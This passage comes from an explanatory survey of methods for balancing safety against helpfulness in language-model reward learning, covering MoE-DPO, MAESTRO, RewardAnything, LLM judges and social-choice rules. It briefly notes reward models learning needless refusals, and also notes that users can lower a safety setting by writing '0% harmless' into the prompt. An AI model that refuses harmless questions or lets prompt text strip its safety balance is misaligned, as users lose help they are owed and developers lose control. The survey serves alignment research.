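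A developer could log the safety coefficients on medical questions, as with ArmoRM's weights, but the coefficients would be harder to interpret. Later layers transform whatever an adapter adds, so a coefficient of 0.3 doesn't mean the adapter has 30% of the influence on the answer.

Kong and colleagues warn that anyone who has the adapters and the evolved gates can easily switch to a less safe setting. They add that no gate can be safer than the adapters it combines.

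### Learning the mixture from preference pairs

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, had gone further in one respect, by learning the mixture itself from preference pairs. Their policy is

π(y|x) = Σ w_k(x) · π_k(y|x)

where each π_k is an expert policy, a complete policy or a separate output layer on a shared model. In Mix-DPO, the weights w_k are the same for every prompt. In MoE-DPO, a gate sets them from the prompt. This averages the policies' probabilities instead of their parameters. Mixing an expert policy that always gives the patient A with one that always gives C therefore never produces B.

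Training repeats the following steps on small batches of preference pairs:

1. For each pair, calculate how likely each expert policy's own reward makes the labelled preference. Multiply by the expert policy's current weight, and rescale the results to sum to one. These are the "responsibilities".
2. Train each expert policy with a loss like DPO's, counting each pair in proportion to its responsibility for it.
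3. Update the weights to match the responsibilities. Mix-DPO averages them, and MoE-DPO trains the gate to predict them from the prompt.

For example, if two expert policies have equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the preferred response, their responsibilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The first learns more from that pair, and the gate learns to give it more weight on similar prompts. MiCRo's mixture of reward models uses the same kind of preference formula, but here the mixture also generates the responses.

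Bohne and colleagues tested the method on the small GPT-2 model by having it write film reviews. The data contained preferences for positive, informative and grammatical reviews:

| Model | Positive sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mix-DPO, shared model | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Mix-DPO, separate models | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

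Sentiment and grammar improved, but informativeness fell in both versions. In the shared version, the mixture was less informative than any of its three parts, which scored between 0.342 and 0.396. The parts had hardly specialised. Their average responsibilities on the pairs they were most associated with were between 0.31 and 0.35, close to the 0.33 of an even split.

The MoE-DPO experiment first trained the gate to distinguish film reviews from book reviews, which it did with about 65% accuracy. Sentiment scores rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. Freezing the gate after this first stage gave the same score for films and a slightly lower one, 0.709, for books. Both kinds of review used the same sentiment reward, so the experiment tests whether a gate can separate topics but not how it would handle conflicting values.

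With preference data about safety, the gate would learn which expert policy best predicts the labels on each kind of prompt, as ArmoRM's gate learns which scores do. Nobody would set a trade-off before or after training. Bohne and colleagues suggest that the gate could also use information about the user. Two patients with the same question might then get different answers because of their profiles, even though neither had asked for more or less caution.

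### One policy for every weighting

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced MAESTRO, which makes the trade-off setting readable again by writing it into the prompt. It trains a single policy on prompts that begin with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. The reward is the sum of the objectives' rewards, weighted by those same percentages. The policy is therefore trained directly on intermediate trade-offs, whereas a soup reaches them only by averaging model weights.

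Choosing which weightings to train on is difficult. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on near-even weightings worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the policy with almost no range of trade-offs. An average over weightings can also hide a failure. If a change raises the score by one point on 90% of weightings and lowers it by one point on the rest, the average rises by 0.8 even though the worst-served users lose a point.

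MAESTRO therefore has an adversary, which keeps shifting practice towards the weightings that the policy serves worst. It draws weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, whose settings αᵢ control how often each objective gets a large share. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw eight weightings, let the policy answer a prompt under each, and calculate the weighted scores. The adversary uses a score's approximate rank within the batch, so that an objective with larger numbers doesn't dominate.
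2. Estimate how the average score would change if αᵢ rose, and call this gᵢ. Replace αᵢ with αᵢ · exp(−0.1 · gᵢ), which makes low-scoring weightings more common.
3. Draw new weightings for 64 prompts from the changed distribution, and train the policy on them.

The goal is to raise the lowest scores, but a low score does not always mean poor training. For the patient, the highest possible weighted sum is 0.9 with all the weight on helpfulness but only 0.55 at equal weights, because the objectives conflict. An adversary that looks for low scores will keep returning to roughly equal weights, even if the policy already does as well as it can there. That may waste some training, but the choice of answer is also hardest at these weights.

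Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with rewarded soups and with Bone Soups, a later variant whose specialists each train on a lopsided mix of rewards instead of a single one. All used LLaMA 2 with seven billion parameters. The area here is what the front covers, so higher is better, unlike in the LLaMA-7B tests:

| Measure | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful, area | 8.79 | 9.48 | 10.59 |
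| Harmless and helpful, worst-served weighting | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Humorous and helpful, area | 5.54 | 6.98 | 8.87 |
| Summaries, area | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| Summaries, worst-served weighting | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.28 |

The first three rows come from BeaverTails, where the reward models disagree strongly, and MAESTRO's lead there is large compared with the variation over five runs. It also stayed ahead when reward models not used in training scored the harmless and helpful answers. On summaries, where the objectives barely conflict, it has no clear advantage over Bone Soups. Training MAESTRO for harmlessness and helpfulness took 8.95 GPU-hours, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for retraining at eleven weightings.

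"50% harmless, 50% helpful" is easier to understand than a coefficient on parameters, but the policy learns the phrase's meaning from the reward models. If the harmlessness model rewards needless refusals, as the one for HH-RLHF did, the policy learns to refuse harmless questions when told to be "100% harmless". The wording around the percentages also matters, since the policy covered less of the range at the extremes without the descriptions of the objectives.

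Anyone who can write the start of the prompt can set the balance. Training rewards the policy for following "0% harmless" as closely as any other setting, so a developer would have to prevent users from writing that line or reject values below a minimum.

The policy even follows percentages for objectives it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the opening instruction, so that it specified humour and helpfulness instead. The policy covered most of the range of one trained for that pair, and four to five times the range of the untrained model given the same instructions. A hospital could therefore ask for "70% caution about drug interactions, 30% directness" and probably see the answers change, even if no reward model had scored either quality.

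## RewardAnything and voting rules: stating the priority openly

MAESTRO puts the trade-off into the policy's prompt as percentages that anyone can read. Developers can also state the priority at the scoring stage, either by describing it in words to the reward model or by choosing a rule for combining scores and defending its properties, as people do with voting systems.

### A reward model that takes written principles

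*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that takes a principle in ordinary language, a prompt and a list of responses. The model writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks all the responses in one pass. A developer can change the model's priorities by editing the principle instead of collecting new preference data.

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles, such as one favouring clear language without jargon, and set 50 aside for testing. For the other 150, four large language models scored and ranked responses by how well each followed the principle. An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking in which enough judges, for example three of the four, agreed on the order of each pair. This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these examples with GRPO, penalising it more for swapping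 two responses of very different quality than two of similar quality.

The training labels therefore come from a vote. Responses that split the judges tend to drop out, so the model trains mostly on cases where the principle is fairly easy to apply.

On the 50 unseen principles, RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it was one of the four judges used to create the answer key. Without principles in training and testing, RewardAnything's accuracy was 67.4%.

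### When length and accuracy count equally

Yu and colleagues then varied the priority on the hard cases in RM-Bench, where a correct but brief answer competes with a wrong answer that is longer and better formatted. The model chose the correct answer 82.5% of the time when the principle was to consider only accuracy, and 81.6% of the time when length counted only between equally correct answers. Performance was notably lower when the principle made length and accuracy equally important. Yu and colleagues conclude that users must state which goal comes first, because the model struggles to resolve the conflict when the priority is unclear.

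That conclusion is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The answer key always puts correctness first. If length and accuracy count equally, a short correct answer and a long wrong one have one merit each, so a model that followed the principle perfectly would have no reason to prefer either. The wording also favored length, because the statement that the two goals were equal was followed by "Worst responses are short and concise." A careful reader could choose the long, wrong answer on that basis. The drop shows that the wording changes the ranking, as intended, but not that the model was confused.

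A second test has a similar problem. The principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" sometimes did worse than "Good responses are preferred", but in these cases the wrong answers are the detailed ones. The best results came from a principle with explicit rules for conflicts, such as always ranking a correct, concise answer above an incorrect, detailed one.

For the patient on blood thinners, different principles lead to different answers, if we use the invented scores from before:

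| Principle | Winner |
|---|---|
| Judge by helpfulness, and consider safety only if helpfulness is equal | A, direct |
| Judge by safety, and consider helpfulness only if safety is equal | C, referral only |
| Treat helpfulness and safety equally | A and C tie |
| Reject answers that name a drug without its risks, then pick the most helpful | B, qualified |

Ranking accuracy strictly above length works because many answers are equally correct, so length often decides between them. Safety scores rarely tie, so under "safety first" helpfulness would almost never matter. The last principle works better because it is a limit on harm, like Llama 2's threshold but written in words.

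### Whether judges follow the stated order

Later tests suggest that reward models and judges follow a stated priority only some of the time. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six of them profiles of simulated users, with values drawn from an international survey and preferences about writing style. In some pairs of responses, one matched the user's values and the other matched the preferred style. Without a stated priority, all six favoured style, by about 33 percentage points on average. Stating the priority helped, but the best model was still right only about 75% of the time when given the full profile. Given only the relevant preferences, the best models scored above 99%, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right statement among roughly 200.

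Popular taste also interferes with how accurately judges apply a stated criterion. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 judges of several sizes an explicit criterion for each comparison. The judges were consistently less accurate when the criterion favoured the less popular response.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) made the task much easier by telling judges which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. The rule was complete. A response won if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on something, the judge had to call the comparison undetermined. The instructions explicitly banned majority voting among the criteria.

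Six open-weight models with reasoning switched off got every clear case right, but they also picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the responses to see which choices were stable. All 577 stable choices across the models followed the majority of the criteria, which was the banned rule.

Models with reasoning enabled broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements, but did much worse when they had to assess the criteria themselves. Pan and colleagues gave them real responses on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Under the same kind of rule, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and one open-weight model did so in 35 of 46. Reasoning helps a judge apply a rule, but it may still miss conflicts that people recognise.

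A developer can have models score each quality separately and then use a short program, instead of the judge, to combine the scores according to a rule.

### Preference learning as a Borda count

Anyone who trains one reward model on many people's comparisons already uses a voting rule, usually without having chosen it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Here, it is a response's average chance of being preferred to each of the other responses.

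The reason is fairly simple. Training adjusts the score r(a) of each response a until the loss stops falling, which happens when

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), summed over every other response b

where p(a, b) is the share of comparisons that a wins against b. The right side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The left side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count gets a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

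Suppose three groups of annotators rank the answers to the patient as follows:

| Group | Share | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Want a direct answer | 40% | A, B, C |
| Want a short answer | 15% | A, C, B |
| Want to know the risks | 45% | B, C, A |

A is the first choice of 55% of people and beats each of the others by 55% to 45%. But the Borda count favours B:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
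|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B, qualified | 45% | – | 85% | **65%** |
| C, referral only | 45% | 15% | – | 30% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures gives B a 57% chance of beating A, although only 45% of people prefer B.

Many people would welcome this result, since B is a reasonable compromise that few people rank last. But without C in the data, A would have won. A would also win if the data contained six nearly identical versions of it, with people evenly split between those versions. The responses in a preference dataset usually come from whatever language models the developer sampled, so the choice of models can determine whether A or B wins even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

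Comparisons don't record how strongly people hold their preferences, which can also hurt a minority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave this information out, which helps the majority only a little and greatly hurts the students who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

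### Choosing a rule by its properties

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining preferences. They draw on social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before they reach the reward model. In another, a model learns to predict each person's ratings, and a stated rule combines the predictions for a representative sample of the population. Conitzer and colleagues expect the result to be fairer and more widely accepted, and to give better answers on factual questions because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

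Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, the properties a good rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward learning:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one response to another, the reward model should score it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it should.

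When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training can provably violate both axioms under a wide range of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. The Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality and fails only the second axiom, so the Pareto violation comes from limits on the scores the model can give.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simple case with one voter. To illustrate it with example numbers, suppose two features describe each of three responses: (1, 0) for the first, (0, 0) for the second and (−0.01, 0.01) for the third. The voter weights the features by 0.1 and 1, so the responses score 0.1, 0 and 0.009, and the third beats the second. Now suppose the reward model's two weights must form a vector of length 1. The model lowers its loss most by separating the first response from the other two, so it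 puts nearly all the weight on the first feature. The third response then scores about −0.01 and falls below the second, contrary to the voter's preference. With several voters, their disagreements can limit the weights in much the same way.

Using a larger model doesn't necessarily prevent this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can also fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks, and they conjecture that it can fail for transformers. Their proofs use specially constructed data, so they don't show how often a real reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

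Ge and colleagues propose a new rule, based on counting how many head-to-head contests each response wins, that satisfies both axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep ordinary training and change the data. They prove that a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the feature differences all have the same length. A developer could move closer to these conditions by rescaling comparisons and collecting more of the rare kinds.

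### When the voters are reward models

Conitzer and colleagues point out that voters could be ethical principles, or reward models for helpfulness and safety, rather than people. Some of the results above still apply.

Pareto optimality carries over easily. If one answer is both more helpful and safer than another, it should win. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the axiom more relevant here because a few principles agree more often than a crowd of annotators. A sum with positive weights always satisfies it, but Llama 2's rule can violate it. On an untagged prompt, an answer that scores 0.14 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness gets a final score of 0.14. It beats an answer that scores 0.20 and 0.05, which is better on both but gets a final score of 0.05.

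The Borda result also applies when a developer merges labels for different qualities into one dataset, because the quality behind each label becomes hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. The reward model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. They then trained reward models that predict a range of scores and used the low end of the range. The better version reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%, versus 68.2% for the ordinary mixed model. If the helpfulness and safety scores stay separate, the Borda result no longer applies and the developer can choose any rule.

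Majority rule does not carry over well from people to reward models. A majority of people has some authority because each person counts once, but a developer can create as many reward models as they like. ArmoRM has two objectives called helpfulness and one called safety, so a majority vote among its experts would partly reflect which datasets were available. Hollender and Kraiczy also question majority consistency for two principles with unequal shares of the vote. The principle with 51% would determine every decision, and a small shift in the shares would make the other decisive. They suggest that a compromise may often be better.

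Arrow's theorem of 1951, the best-known result in social choice, has a different meaning for reward models. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking and respect unanimous preferences. The order of two options must also depend only on how voters rank those two. The Borda count breaks this condition because the presence of a third option, C, can help B beat A. With three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions.

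The principle "judge by safety, and consider helpfulness only if safety is equal" makes the safety model a dictator in Arrow's sense. Among objectives, a dictatorship is just a strict priority, which a developer might have good reasons to choose, though it would be unacceptable among people. Arrow's theorem also assumes that voters supply only rankings. Reward models produce numerical scores, which would allow other rules once a developer has put them on a common scale.

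Fairness between voters matters less too. Democratic rules usually give everyone an equal vote, but safety and helpfulness need not count equally. Reward models don't vote strategically either, although a large spread in scores can have the same effect as exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6. The first gives it 0 instead, which lowers the average from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6. The median would also limit the influence of a reward model with extreme scores, but only with at least three models.

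Whatever the rule, each reward model still reflects the views of the people who labelled its data, such as the 70 annotators for Safe RLHF's cost model.

### Objections to stated rules

Written principles can leave the hard cases to whoever applies them. If a principle rejects answers that name a drug "without its risks", a judge still has to decide whether "check the label first" is enough of a warning. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models whether responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Any two agreed only about 70% of the time, and many disagreements came from different readings of the same principle.

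More specific wording helps less than one might hope. In a case from *Judging the Judges* (2026), a rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. One response argued the opposite, and the judges still gave it very different scores from one another.

But when judges disagree about a written rule, people can see which words caused the problem and change them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues use such disagreements to find where a rule needs a clearer definition or more examples. Pan and colleagues suggest first working out which comparisons the written rule settles, then recording any extra assumption used to settle the rest. A learned gate has no wording to correct, and it always picks a winner.

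Another objection is that no voting rule has every desirable property, so choosing one is partly arbitrary. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which each option wins under one of three well-known rules. A developer who looked at the results first could pick whichever rule gave the answer they preferred.

This is a good reason to choose the rule before seeing the results, but not to avoid choosing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences already contains a collective decision rule. Developers who don't choose one usually get something like the Borda count, with its weaknesses. They can at least use the axioms to see what they are giving up.

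Stated rules may also predict people's choices less well than learned weights. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. After excluding two judges with a strong position bias, they found that judges who picked different winners still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how judges weigh the attributes. Learning new weights from reference labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a test with four judges and six attributes, learned weights beat a written rubric with the same attributes for three judges and were 0.07 points behind for the fourth. ArmoRM's gate likewise beat fixed weights on RewardBench.

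Weights that agree more with the labels are better at reproducing past choices, including trade-offs that nobody would defend if asked. This agreement is useful evidence of what people prefer, but it can't settle what the priority should be. Weights learned to predict choices can also be stated openly to some extent. Cao and colleagues learn one fixed set of weights for each dataset, so a developer could publish them and change any that seem wrong.

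Even a stated rule can pick the wrong response if the scores it combines don't reflect the user's own judgments. Pan and colleagues applied one fixed rule to human raters' scores on separate criteria and compared the result with each rater's overall verdict. The rule picked the wrong response in 0.6% of cases when it used the rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average of other raters' scores. The patient might fully agree with a published rule for weighing safety against helpfulness and still get the wrong answer, because the reward models' helpfulness scores are based on other people's judgments.
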